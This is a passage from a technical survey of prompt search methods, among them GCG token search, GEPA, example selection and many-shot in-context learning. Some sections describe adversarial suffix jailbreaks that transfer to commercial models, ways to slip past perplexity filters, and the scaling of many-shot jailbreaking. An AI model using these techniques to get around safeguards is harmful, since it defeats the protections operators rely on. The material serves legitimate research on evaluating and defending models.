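*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) examined both problems in Gemma 2 2B. It searched for ten-token prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature, rather than prompts that produce a chosen output. A feature is a direction in the model's internal states that responds to a particular kind of text, such as passages about magnets. GCG works the same way for this target, with the feature's activation in place of the loss.

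The gradient estimate was tested on prompts from earlier searches on 50 features, using new swaps from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradients. A token near the top of this list was hardly more likely to help than one near the bottom, though the largest improvements were more common near the top. Many tokens to which the model assigned a high probability at a position also helped despite having poor gradients, so GCG would have left them off its shortlists. Most of the tokens that the estimate ranked last were punctuation and formatting.

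An estimate this noisy can still be useful, because GCG tests hundreds of swaps per step and only one of them has to be good. But the noise also means a search can miss a good prompt that is only one swap away.

GCG's results also depend heavily on chance. When Cardoso and colleagues repeated GCG from the same starting prompt, the best and worst of three runs typically differed by 20% of the highest activation seen in ordinary text. In 62% of cases, starting from model-written text gave a better result than starting from random tokens. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence that no suitable prompt exists.

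ADAPT begins by building several groups of prompts from tokens that have high probability under the model. It then improves the prompts by swapping tokens, choosing some swaps using gradients and others using the model's predictions. The groups don't compete with one another at first, which keeps the search from filling up with near-copies of one early success. In its developers' tests, ADAPT found a stronger prompt than GCG for 70% of 486 features, even though they ran GCG from six starting prompts and used the best result.

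The agents in *Claudini* worked on the same problem. Their few new ideas were mostly ways to escape local minima, such as replacing some tokens at random after a number of steps without improvement.

More search steps don't always help. In one of Akar's searches for prompts that produce German answers, the loss fell quickly at first but changed little after about 100 of the 250 steps. Starting from the readable instruction "Please answer in German" instead of a meaningless string gave the same success rates on two models and slightly lower rates on two others.

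### Position and length

Where the searcher places the new tokens can make a large difference. In Akar's tests on Gemma 2 2B at strength 2, hard strings led to German answers 87% of the time when placed after the question and 60% when placed before it. But *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) tested both positions on five models and found that neither was consistently better.

Longer prompts give the search more freedom, and they can do at least nearly as well as shorter ones if the extra tokens can be harmless filler. But they also have more possible token swaps and take longer to test. Akar tried suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and found that going beyond 20 improved results little for the extra time.

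The prompt length needed to produce an exact string depends on the string. Geiping and colleagues varied the length of both the prompt and the number that the model had to produce. Longer numbers needed longer prompts, and the required prompt length may have grown faster than the length of the number, but the results were too noisy to tell. They note that a better search method might give a different relationship, so the measurements don't establish how long the shortest working prompt is.

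### Strings that people and filters can notice

GCG does not optimize for readability, and the prompts it finds usually look like gibberish, mixing languages, code, punctuation and fragments of words. Geiping and colleagues found some patterns in them, including brackets that the prompt opens and the model then closes in its answer. They also found tokens that rarely occur in ordinary text.

A developer can look for such strings by measuring how predictable the input is. The usual measure is perplexity, which for a prompt of n tokens is

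exp(−(1/n) × [ln P(u₁) + ln P(u₂ | u₁) + … + ln P(uₙ | u₁, …, uₙ₋₁)])

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing from at each position. The earlier estimate from Shannon's experiments implies a perplexity of about three to ten for an ideal model on ordinary English. For tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 32,000, it is typically 32,000 or more. A filter can compute a prompt's perplexity in one pass and reject the prompt if it is above some limit.

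Such a filter would also reject some harmless input, like a list of serial numbers, and it can miss a short strange string in a long normal text because it averages over the whole text. Human readers can miss these strings too. Geiping and colleagues point out that their Chinese strings are obvious nonsense to anyone who reads Chinese, but someone who doesn't might paste one into a chatbot and ask for a translation.

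A searcher can try to get past a perplexity filter by penalizing unlikely text in the loss, but this makes the search harder. When Cardoso and colleagues added such a penalty to GCG, larger penalties led to weaker activations. Three people rated how clearly the prompts for 60 features showed what each feature responds to, and a moderate penalty made no significant difference to their ratings. Prompts that activated a feature very strongly were mostly understandable even without a penalty, so part of the gibberish may come from searches that failed to reach strong activations.

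Typing out the text of some found strings doesn't reproduce them, because the tokenizer splits the text into different tokens. The *Claudini* experiment excluded targets with this problem but allowed any tokens in the prompts. Geiping and colleagues reduced the problem by mostly using tokens made of ordinary keyboard characters.

### Transfer to other models

Someone with only black-box access can't compute gradients for the model they want to control. They can run the search on an open model instead and hope that the resulting string also works on the target. Zou and colleagues made this more likely by adding up the losses for many requests and several open models, so that the search looked for one string that worked for all of them. On commercial models of the time, success rates reached 84% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% for Claude. The researchers suggest that the OpenAI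 models were more vulnerable because Vicuna, one of the open models in the search, was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

Akar measured transfer with the harmless German target. In each search, Akar looked for one suffix that worked for 20 questions, then tested it on 30 new questions with the same model and on the original 20 with related models.

| Model used in the search | Original questions | New questions | Related models, original questions |
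|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 90% | 73% | Gemma 1.1 2B: 65%; Gemma 2 9B: 5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 95% | 80% | Qwen2.5 1.5B: 95%; Qwen3 4B: 60% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95% | 97% | Llama 3.2 1B: 95% |

The suffixes worked fairly well on new questions and on models of similar or smaller size, but less well on larger ones. The suffix found on Gemma 2 2B almost never worked on Gemma 2 9B, although the larger model can answer in German when asked.

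In a further test, Akar stopped the search on Gemma 2 2B halfway, had GPT-5.5 rewrite the string as fluent text, and then resumed the search. The new suffix worked on 97% of the new questions with Gemma 2 2B and on all 30 with the 9-billion-parameter model. The rewritten text probably expressed the request in words that both models had learned to follow, while the earlier string relied on peculiarities of the smaller model.

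## Hand-written prompts and automatic search over readable text

Each of Akar's GCG searches tested about 128,000 strings to find one that makes a model answer English questions in German. A person would write "Please answer in German" and probably succeed on the first try. They know what the words mean and that chat models usually follow instructions, so hardly any other string is worth trying.

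Prompt engineering, the work of writing and revising prompts by hand, is a black-box search with very few trials. Someone might try ten wordings on five examples each. They make up for the small number of trials by reading the outputs, which can suggest changes that a score alone would not. For example, if a model adds up a bill correctly but leaves out the currency, the output might score zero, but someone who reads it can ask for the currency in the next prompt.

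Chollet, in *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (2023), compares a model to a database of millions of small programs learned in training, and a prompt to a search query. In a prompt that asks for a poem to be rewritten in the style of Shakespeare, the words "rewrite this in the style of" select the program, and "Shakespeare" and the poem are its inputs. A different wording, such as "lyrically rephrase", selects a nearby program that behaves a little differently. The first wording may not select the best program for the task, so people have to try several.

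Chollet offers this only as a mental model. It explains why rewording can help, but nearby prompts don't always produce similar outputs. In the tests by Angell and colleagues, one rewording made a harmful answer about 300 million times as likely.

### Letting a model write the prompts

Language models can also write sensible prompts, so a program can run the search without a person:

1. Give a language model, the proposer, a description of the task or some solved examples, and have it write several prompts.
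2. Run the target model with each prompt on examples with known answers, and compute the average score.
3. Show the proposer the results and have it write new prompts.
4. When the budget runs out, take the best prompt and test it on examples that played no part in the search.

Automatic search over readable text requires only black-box access and an automatic way to score answers. Researchers call one run of the system on one example a rollout. Testing 20 prompts on 50 examples takes 1,000 rollouts.

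APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer), a method from 2022, consists mainly of steps 1 and 2. It leaves out its optional further rounds by default, and Chen notes in *Simplicity Goes Far* (2026) that these rounds stopped helping after the first few. OPRO, from 2023, relies on step 3, showing the proposer earlier prompts with their scores and asking for better ones. However, a score of 62 out of 100 contains no information about what went wrong in the other 38 cases.

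Evolutionary methods such as EvoPrompt keep a population of prompts. In each round, a language model rewrites single prompts or combines two of them, and the method keeps the highest-scoring prompts for the next round. If one prompt contains an instruction to show working step by step and another contains an instruction to answer in dollars, a combination may contain both. PromptBreeder also evolves the instructions the model follows when rewriting prompts.

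Another option is to train the proposer. StablePrompt (2024) does this with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the proposer's weights so that it writes more prompts like those that scored well. Chen tested how much this adds by running the same search without changing the weights. On six classification datasets, the average score was 76.7% with training and 77.1% without, and the untrained version cost about a third as much. Training raised the score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, from 54.1% to 55.9%. On tasks that involve working out an instruction from examples, the trained version scored 4.4 points higher, but running the untrained version for about three times as long closed the gap.

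Li and colleagues trained investigator models to find prompts that bring out a stated behavior, rather than prompts that raise a task score. They collected a target model's responses to ordinary prompts, then trained the investigator to write each prompt given its response. Further training rewarded prompts that made the desired response likely and encouraged a variety of strategies. The training takes a lot of compute, but afterward the investigator can write candidates for a new target right away, while GCG has to start over.

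### How GEPA uses mistakes

In *GEPA* (2025), Agrawal, Tan and colleagues have the proposer read what the target model did, much as a person would. The name is short for Genetic-Pareto, and the method works as follows:

1. Divide the examples into a feedback set and a validation set. Score the starting prompt on every validation example and put it in a pool.
2. Choose a prompt from the pool to revise.
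3. Run it on a few feedback examples. Record the model's reasoning, answers and scores, along with any written feedback, such as an error message.
4. Have a language model read this record, work out what went wrong and write a revised prompt.
5. Run the revised prompt on the same few examples. If it does no better than the old one, discard it. Otherwise, score it on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.
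6. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the highest average validation score.

Step 2 favors prompts that do better than the rest on some validation examples. Suppose there are four examples. Prompt A gets examples 1, 2 and 3 right, prompt B gets 3 and 4 right, and prompt C gets only 3 right. GEPA drops C, because A does at least as well on every example and better on some. It then chooses A with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5, in proportion to the number of examples on which each has the top score. A search that always revised the prompt with the best average would revise A and not B, even though only B solves example 4. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, always revising the prompt with the best average raised the average score by 6.05 points, compared with 12.44 for GEPA's rule.

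One of the tasks was HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The system searches once, summarizes the results, and then writes a second search query. The starting prompt for the second query named only the inputs and the output. GEPA's version includes an instruction to look for what the first search missed. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, the query should name the region.

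The table shows average scores over six tasks, which also included competition mathematics, fact-checking, following precise instructions and protecting private information.

| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| MIPROv2 (searches over instructions and solved examples together) | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on the model's weights | 48.9 | – |
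| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |

GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 rollouts per task, while reinforcement learning used 24,000. Most of GEPA's rollouts went to validation, and it needed only 79 to 737 rollouts on feedback examples to reach its best prompts.

Prompts that GEPA found with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts optimized on GPT-4.1 mini itself.

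### Successors to GEPA

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ESPO*, argue that GEPA looks at too few mistakes at a time. If it reads three per round, it needs about 15 rounds to have a 95% chance of coming across every kind. Their method reads all the mistakes at once:

1. Run the starting prompt on all training examples, and have a language model sort the mistakes into three to seven patterns.
2. Write new prompts in four ways: fix the causes of the mistakes, shorten the prompt, soften or remove rules that apply too often, and add missing facts.
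3. Combine and refine the best candidates in two more rounds, keeping at most ten.
4. Draw 20 random samples of the validation set, with repeats allowed, and choose the prompt that wins most often.

With 70 training and 30 validation examples, this probably takes only several hundred rollouts. On seven benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average score was 74.7%, compared with 70.9% for GEPA, and the prompts were 47% shorter. A third of the lead came from one fact-checking task, and the two methods tied on grade-school mathematics. Step 4 can't add information, because every sample comes from the same 30 examples. A prompt that scored well on those examples by chance will usually also score best on most of the samples.

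Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers*, improve instructions without repeated rounds. They recorded an AI agent's attempts at 35 to 50 tasks, then gave the records to a coding agent, a model that can write and run programs, and asked it for better instructions. The coding agent wrote programs to count each kind of failure across all the records, then read the attempts that looked most informative. In one set of records, it found that 123 of the first agent's 284 uses of a tool were exact repeats. One such analysis costs about $1.60.

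The table shows the percentage of test tasks that GPT-5.4-mini completed with each prompt, averaged over three runs. SkillOpt edits a document of instructions in small steps and keeps an edit only if the validation score rises.

| Tasks | Starting prompt | Coding agent | GEPA | SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text game | 56.7 | 83.3 | 74.0 | 68.0 |
| Retail customer service | 32.5 | 40.0 | 39.2 | 38.3 |
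| Telecom customer service | 19.2 | 39.2 | 17.5 | 25.8 |
| Spreadsheets | 39.3 | 51.3 | 60.7 | 38.7 |

GEPA was limited to 120 rollouts here, a small fraction of what Agrawal and colleagues used. When the other methods also received separate validation data and could run new attempts freely, the coding agent still led on two of the four benchmarks. Each test had only 40 or 50 tasks, so the retail difference is less than one task.

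Other successors keep GEPA's loop. *GEPA-Curator* (2026) adds a curation step. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, it improved on the starting prompt by 9.7 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the proposer and by 11.4 with Claude Opus 5. GEPA improved on it by 6.3 and 6.4. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) revises several prompts at once and runs 20 full validations instead of GEPA's 30. One or another of its variants had the best score on seven of ten combinations of model and dataset, though having several variants gave it more chances to win.

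Much of the benefit may come from writing many prompts and keeping the best. Chen tested this with a method close to APE, in which the proposer is given a few random examples and writes a prompt without feedback on mistakes. On GEPA's six tasks with GPT-4.1 mini, this method and GEPA both averaged 61.1%, but the simpler method used 55% fewer rollouts and cost $7.70 instead of $11.34. GEPA scored higher on HotpotQA (65% to 59%) and one of the two mathematics tests, and the simpler method scored higher on fact-checking, following precise instructions and privacy.

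These were single runs, and Chen gave the simple method more rollouts on the fact-checking task after a small search did poorly. With the small search's result, the method would have averaged 59.6% but used about 690 rollouts per task, less than a fifth of GEPA's 3,936.

### What fluent text leaves out

By the earlier estimate from Shannon's experiments, there are about 10⁴⁵ to 10⁹⁸ ordinary English texts of 100 tokens, compared with 10⁵³⁰ possible sequences of that length from a vocabulary of 200,000. Even 10⁴⁵ texts are far too many to search exhaustively, but a proposer mostly writes texts related to the task. This helps when a suitable prompt is easy to describe in words, such as the request to repeat the target, which the token searches in *Claudini* missed.

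Restricting the search to readable text excludes the unreadable strings that token searches find, and some of them may work better than any fluent prompt. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compared GEPA with a search over short token sequences. Both methods produced openings for the answers of two models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. The token search found openings that led to more correct answers in mathematics than GEPA's did, although it had no access to the solutions. The comparison included only one GEPA run per model. For harder targets, nobody knows how many outputs can be produced only by unreadable prompts.

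Fluent prompts can have odd effects. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, rewarding prompts that made GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics while still giving correct instructions. The resulting prompt mixed irrelevant trivia into the instructions, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. Most answers ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number.

### Comparisons with hand-written prompts

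*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) compared four prompts on the same test questions, using two recent models that reason before they answer. One prompt was a single line, one was a longer prompt that a person wrote following standard advice, and the other two came from GEPA and SkillOpt. For HotpotQA, the models received the relevant articles mixed in with others, and the score measures how well the words of the answer match those of the correct answer. MATH-500 consists of competition math problems.

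| Prompt | HotpotQA, DeepSeek V4 Flash | HotpotQA, Qwen3.8 27B | MATH-500, DeepSeek V4 Flash | MATH-500, Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 81.5 | 82.2 | 85.2 | 82.8 |
| Hand-written | 79.4 | 79.7 | 87.2 | 86.8 |
| GEPA | 80.9 | 82.2 | 90.8 | 90.4 |
| SkillOpt | 75.3 | 78.9 | 85.6 | 86.4 |

On HotpotQA, no other prompt beat the one-line prompt. For Qwen, GEPA returned that line unchanged after 1,220 evaluations. The longer hand-written prompt made both models slightly worse, and SkillOpt made them worse still. One of SkillOpt's edits added an instruction to include qualifying phrases, which made DeepSeek's answers too long to match the reference answers.

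On MATH-500, GEPA clearly improved both models' results. Part of DeepSeek's gain came from answer format, since GEPA's prompt includes instructions for giving exact values instead of decimals and for marking multiple-choice answers. Qwen solved 22 of the 250 problems only with GEPA's prompt and three only with the single-line prompt. GEPA's longer prompt raised the average number of tokens per problem by 63%, even though the model wrote less.

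The comparison was unequal because the researchers used the hand-written prompt as it was, while GEPA had between 430 and 445 evaluations on MATH-500 to improve its own. A fairer comparison would let the prompt's writer test and revise it just as often.

Optimizers improve a prompt less when a person has already tuned it well. In a pilot by Giummarra and colleagues, neither GEPA nor SkillOpt improved on a carefully tuned starting prompt. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GEPA started from a hand-written prompt for a model that reviews another model's use of tools. It raised one accuracy score from 91.0% to 92.5% and another from 87.6% to 90.4%, but the prompt grew from 358 to 1,599 tokens. Liu and colleagues chose weak starting prompts to leave more room for improvement. For one task, the starting prompt was "Refuse to answer", which scored 1.6%. We can't use gains from such a start to judge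 how an optimizer compares with a competent person.

Some gains also come from the software around the prompt. *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?* (2025) compared a carefully written manual prompt with prompts built in DSPy, a programming framework that includes several optimizers. In one comparison, the DSPy version outperformed the manual prompt even before any optimization.

An optimized prompt may lose its advantage on another model. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) used GEPA with DeepSeek-V3.2 and reached 100% on an algebra test and 94.4% on a test of graduate-level science. Hand-written prompts did better than GEPA's on both tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and on the algebra test with GLM 5. Judging by the percentages, each test appears to have about 36 questions, so one question changes a score by almost three points.

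Newer models can still benefit, as the MATH-500 results show, but the benefit depends on what the model does without help. GEPA raised GPT-4.1 mini from 38% to 69% on HotpotQA in 2025 but didn't improve the two newer models. Only GPT-4.1 mini had to search for the articles itself, so the tasks weren't quite the same.

In security testing, skilled people have often found ways around defenses that automated searches missed, though automated searches can cover many more requests.

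### Searches that find no improvement

*Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six optimizers, including APE, OPRO, EvoPrompt and PromptBreeder but not GEPA, each with a budget of about 100 candidate prompts. Each optimizer ran three times on each of four tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. In 49% of the 72 runs, the final prompt did worse than asking the model without an optimized prompt.

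The results depended strongly on the task. On HelpSteer2, which asks for ratings of answers in a fixed format, all six methods raised the average score, by up to 6.8 points. The best gains on the other tasks were 1.1, 0.7 and 0.6 points. If all 18 runs on HelpSteer2 improved the score, then about 65% of the runs on the other tasks lowered it.

Zhang and colleagues explain the exception by noting that Claude Haiku could write the required format but did so only when the prompt asked for it. The other tasks accepted ordinary prose, which the model already wrote well. On Amazon Nova Lite, a cheaper model, only one of the six methods helped on HelpSteer2, while four helped on a task where only one had helped Claude Haiku.

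They also tested systems in which one model passes its answer to another. For each of three tasks and two models, they tried all 100 combinations of ten prompts for the first step and ten for the second. The best pair was at most 3.3 points better than the pair that combined the best prompt for each step. In such systems, a searcher can therefore optimize each prompt separately, comparing 20 prompts instead of 100 pairs.

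Useful prompts can be hard to identify when they are scored on a mix of tasks. A prompt that helps with algebra may hurt in geometry, so its average score over both may look like any other prompt's. *p1* (2026) found that adding more varied examples can make prompts harder to tell apart, even though it reduces the random error in each score. Optimization worked better on sets of similar examples.

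Some searches also succeed consistently. In *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026), two optimizers improved Qwen3 32B's scores on three sets of claims about tables, and repeating the searches with different random choices usually changed the scores by less than 2%. By contrast, *SPLICE* (2026), an evolutionary method, beat earlier published results on two reasoning benchmarks by only about 0.7 points, a gap that the paper says could come from differences in tuning, model version or formatting.

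### Lucky winners

An optimizer keeps the prompt with the highest validation score, and that prompt may just have been lucky. Suppose k prompts are all exactly as good as the starting prompt. On n validation examples, the best of them will still seem better by roughly

(σ/√n) × √(2 ln k)

Here σ is the standard deviation, across examples, of the difference between a candidate's score and the starting prompt's. Giummarra and colleagues use this formula to check their results. For GEPA with DeepSeek on HotpotQA, n was 100, k was 9 and σ was 0.181, so luck alone could produce a gain of about 3.8 points. The observed gain was 1.3 points, and it became a loss of 0.8 points on the test questions. On MATH-500, luck alone could produce a gain of about 3.4 points. The observed gain was 6.0 points, and the gain on the test questions was 4.4.

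Zhang and colleagues recommend writing 10 to 20 prompts, testing them on 20 questions and optimizing further only if the best one gains more than two points. This check may be unreliable, because the formula gives a gain of about five points from luck alone with 15 prompts and a σ of only 0.1.

*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) makes this comparison by simulating how much the best of N prompts would appear to gain if none were better than the starting prompt. It found no real gain in detecting abusive comments in several languages, then checked whether the optimizer had picked the wrong candidate. No other candidate was significantly better than the final choice in any of 12 runs.

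Luck explains only some of the large drops that Chen reports between validation and final test scores. On a competition mathematics test, the winning prompt for GPT-4.1 mini scored 80% in validation and 48% in the final test. The search compared 20 prompts on 15 problems each. If every prompt had a true success rate of 48%, the best would be expected to score about 72% in validation, so luck could account for most of this drop.

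On IFBench, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, the scores were 96.7% on the validation examples and 51.5% on the test examples. Choosing the best of 20 prompts on 30 examples would raise a true rate of 51.5% to only about 69% by luck, so the validation examples were probably easier than the test examples, or different in some other way.

More searching can then make the result worse. When Chen tripled the number of rollouts on a mathematics benchmark, validation scores rose but test scores fell. *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (2025) found the same kind of overfitting in a search that keeps several of the best prompts at each step.

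Reading an optimized prompt can sometimes reveal why it fails. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) used GEPA to revise the instructions for an agent that works on the command line. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after one set of tasks and 195 after another. Much of the added text was lessons about individual tasks, and the prompt from the first set made the agent worse on new tasks.

### How many examples a prompt needs

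A longer prompt has more room for details that help only with the examples used to find it. Yu and colleagues prove how many examples are enough to prevent this. They assume that the examples are independent draws from the same source as future queries, and they count a prompt as successful on a query if its loss is below a chosen threshold. The theorem covers every prompt of up to L tokens at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, each prompt's success rate on the examples is within ε of its success rate on future queries if the number of examples N is at least about

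(√(8L ln V) + √(½ ln(1/δ)))² / ε²

For example, a prompt might have up to 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000. To know its success rate to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence, we set ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05. The square roots are 98.8 and 1.2, which add up to 100, so the formula gives 100² / 0.01, or one million examples. For a prompt of 200 tokens, it gives about two million, because the first square root makes up nearly all of the sum.

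This bound is very loose. With 100 examples, it guarantees only that the two success rates differ by at most 1,000 percentage points, although they can't differ by more than 100. A standard counting argument already does better. For one prompt chosen in advance, the probability that its success rate on N examples is off by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2Nε²). If M prompts are possible, the probability that any of them is off by that much is at most M times as large. It stays below δ if

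N ≥ (ln M + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²)

The number of examples required depends on how many prompts the search could return:

| Prompts that the search could return | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| All sequences of up to 100 tokens | 61,000 |
| Ordinary English of 100 tokens, by the estimate above | 5,400 to 11,400 |
| 20 prompts written before validation | 330 |
| One finished prompt, tested on new examples | 185 |

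Restricting a search to fluent text therefore also reduces the risk of overfitting. The figure for 20 prompts applies to Chen's simple method, because its proposer never receives the validation scores. It doesn't strictly apply to GEPA, which uses those scores to select which prompts to revise. A final test on new examples can check for overfitting with any method.

Yu and colleagues also show that, without further assumptions, the number of examples must grow in proportion to prompt length. They construct a transformer that has memorized a separate prompt for every possible set of examples. Each prompt makes the transformer answer its own set correctly, but almost no other queries. With 100 examples and a vocabulary of 200,000, a 36-token prompt is long enough to score at least 90 percentage points higher on the examples than on future queries, with 90% probability.

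Ordinary models don't work like this lookup table. GEPA's prompt for Qwen on MATH-500 was about 1,250 tokens longer than the one-line instruction. The search used only 250 training and validation problems, but the prompt's gain held on 250 new ones.

### The approaches compared

The trials counted in the table require different amounts of compute. A GCG trial only computes the probability of a fixed target, while a rollout may involve pages of reasoning or a long series of actions.

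| Approach | Trials | Access | Readable? | Transfer to other models | Suitable targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Often a dozen prompts or fewer | Outputs | Yes | Often good, because the prompt relies on meaning | Anything a person can describe in words |
| Propose and select (Chen) | 320 to 7,068 rollouts per task | Outputs and a scorer | Yes, and fairly short | Probably good for short, general instructions | Output formats and precise instructions |
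| GEPA (Agrawal and colleagues) | 1,839 to 7,051 rollouts per task | Outputs, a scorer and preferably written feedback | Yes, but often long | Mixed | Tasks with several steps and informative mistakes |
| One analysis by a coding agent (Singh and colleagues) | Records of 35 to 50 tasks | Records of earlier attempts | Yes | Probably best for agents that make similar mistakes | Agents that repeat the same mistakes |
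| A trained prompt writer | Many in training, then few per target | The target model's outputs or probabilities, and the writer's weights | Usually | Depends on the models used in training | Many targets of the same kind |
| GCG | About 256,000 tests in 500 steps | Weights and gradients | Rarely | Often poor on larger models | Exact strings and internal states |

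## What a long context changes for search

Most of the searches described so far use only a tiny part of a long context window. GCG typically adjusts about 20 tokens, and GEPA's prompts are one or two thousand tokens long. A million-token window could also hold manuals, past conversations and hundreds of worked examples. Researchers use the term in-context learning for a model picking up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights.

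Raising the length limit can't make the best available prompt worse, because the searcher can still use every shorter prompt. But adding text to a particular prompt can make it worse, and longer prompts take more compute to test.

### Choosing and ordering examples

A search over whole examples has far fewer options than a search over tokens. Suppose a company has 10,000 solved customer questions and wants to put 100 of them in a prompt. There are 10,000 choices for the first example, 9,999 for the second, and so on:

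10,000 × 9,999 × … × 9,901 ≈ 6 × 10³⁹⁹

The examples allow about 10^400 prompts, roughly the number of sequences of 75 freely chosen tokens. If the examples average 100 tokens each, 100 of them fill 10,000 tokens, and choosing those tokens freely would allow about 10^53,010 sequences. Still, nobody could try all 10^400 prompts, since even a single set of 100 examples has about 10^158 possible orders.

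The simplest methods choose examples individually, without testing combinations. KATE, covered in the survey *Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models* (2026), turns each example into a vector and picks the ones closest to the new question, so the chosen examples may all illustrate the same point.

A greedy search adds one example at a time and keeps whichever helps most. Choosing 100 examples from 10,000 this way means testing almost a million sets, each on many validation questions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, avoid most of this work by using a small model:

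1. Train a soft prompt for the task on the small model, leaving its weights fixed.
2. For each example, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the soft prompt, at the start and after each round of training. This shows how the example would change the soft prompt.
3. Add examples one at a time, so that the average gradient of the chosen set is as close as possible to the average for all the training examples.
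4. Replace chosen examples with unchosen ones, up to 32 times, as long as this brings the averages closer.

Steps 3 and 4 take only a few minutes. In tests with 4 to 128 examples on nine datasets, the chosen sets did about 4% better than random ones on two models with around 70 billion parameters, and about 2% better on five other models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.

Another way to save model calls is to train a small network to predict how well a set of examples will work. *Data Efficient Sample Selection for In-Context Learning* (Venktesh V, Levi and Anand, 2026) spends many of its calls on sets near the border between good and mediocre, so that the network learns to tell them apart. On small language models, accuracy was 8% to 16% higher than with earlier methods that used linear prediction. *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* (2026) also accounts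 for the order of examples. Its search keeps four partial sequences, extends each by one example at a time, and gives more weight to examples near the question.

Changing only the order of the examples in a prompt can change accuracy by tens of percentage points, according to *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026). Earlier studies found that order matters less as the number of examples grows, but Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* that this depends on the task. They tested each set of examples in five random orders. In classification, results varied little between orders when there were many examples, but in mathematics and questions about detective stories, where each example included a worked solution, they varied more as examples were added.

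Choosing the most similar questions also failed on these reasoning tasks, although it worked for sorting bank customers' requests. Two geometry problems can look alike but need different methods.

Chung and colleagues arrange the examples so that the subject changes gradually, somewhat as it does in a textbook. They turn each example into a vector and look for an order in which the path through the vectors has few sharp turns. This resembles the traveling salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a list of cities. An approximate method can order 128 examples in less than a minute.

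The new order raised accuracy by 0.6 points with 16 examples, 1.5 with 32, 3.0 with 64 and 1.1 with 128, averaged over three tasks and two models, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 14B. To test whether smoothness caused the gain, the researchers also built orders that kept similar examples together but had sharp turns. On the two mathematics tasks, the smooth order was more accurate in all 16 comparisons, by 0.2 to 7.7 points.

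### What more examples add

In 2024, several studies found that hundreds or thousands of examples could work much better than a few. One of them, Anthropic's *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, fitted a curve to the effect. With n examples, the average negative log-probability of the kind of response they demonstrated was roughly

K + C × n^(−α)

K, C and α depend on the model and the task. If α is 0.5, using four times as many examples halves the part of the loss above K. The same kind of curve fitted both harmless tasks and attacks. Further safety training raised C but hardly changed α, so an attack needed more examples but still became more effective as their number grew. If α is 0.5, doubling C means an attacker needs four times as many examples to reach the same loss. Checking and altering the prompt before the model received it worked better, reducing the attack's success rate in one test from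 61% to 2%.

On ordinary tasks, the gains from adding examples often stop long before the window is full. In *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Gemini models stopped improving on algebra problems at about ten examples, and usually got worse beyond 50. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports that the accuracy of four small models rose and then fell as examples were added, and that larger models also did much worse with more than 900 examples.

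The limit may come partly from training. In *MachineLearningLM* (2025), going from 8 to 512 examples improved GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 4.7% and o3-mini's by 1.8%, though o3-mini did worse with 512 than with 64. A model trained specifically to learn from many examples improved by more than 15%.

Models that reason before answering seem to benefit more from worked solutions. Chung and colleagues found that Qwen3 14B solved 66.2% of geometry problems with 16 examples and 73.1% with 128. Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't reason before answering, got worse at mathematics with more examples. GPT-5.2 stayed at about 76% on geometry but improved from 80.5% to 85.7% on the detective stories.

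They also tested whether Qwen3 used the solutions, by replacing each one with the solution to the first problem while keeping the correct final answers. With this change, accuracy rose only from 67.0% with 16 examples to 70.6% with 128. About half of the improvement therefore didn't depend on each problem being paired with its own solution.

The choice of examples can matter much more than their number. In one setting tested in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), replacing random examples with ones retrieved from the training data cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. The retrieved examples were difficult problems with long solutions, and the paper attributes the drop to the added length and to distraction from the question. In a mathematical model of step-by-step reasoning, *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026) finds that more examples can help when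 there are few reasoning steps but hurt when there are many.

GPT-5.2 and the other models named here are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so newer models may keep improving for longer.

### What each test costs

GCG computes a gradient for every vocabulary token at every position. With a million positions and a vocabulary of 200,000, the table of gradients has 2 × 10¹¹ numbers and takes up 400 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A searcher can instead store one gradient vector per position and multiply it by the tokens' input vectors to compute that position's row of the table when needed. At 4,096 numbers per vector, the million vectors take up about 8 gigabytes.

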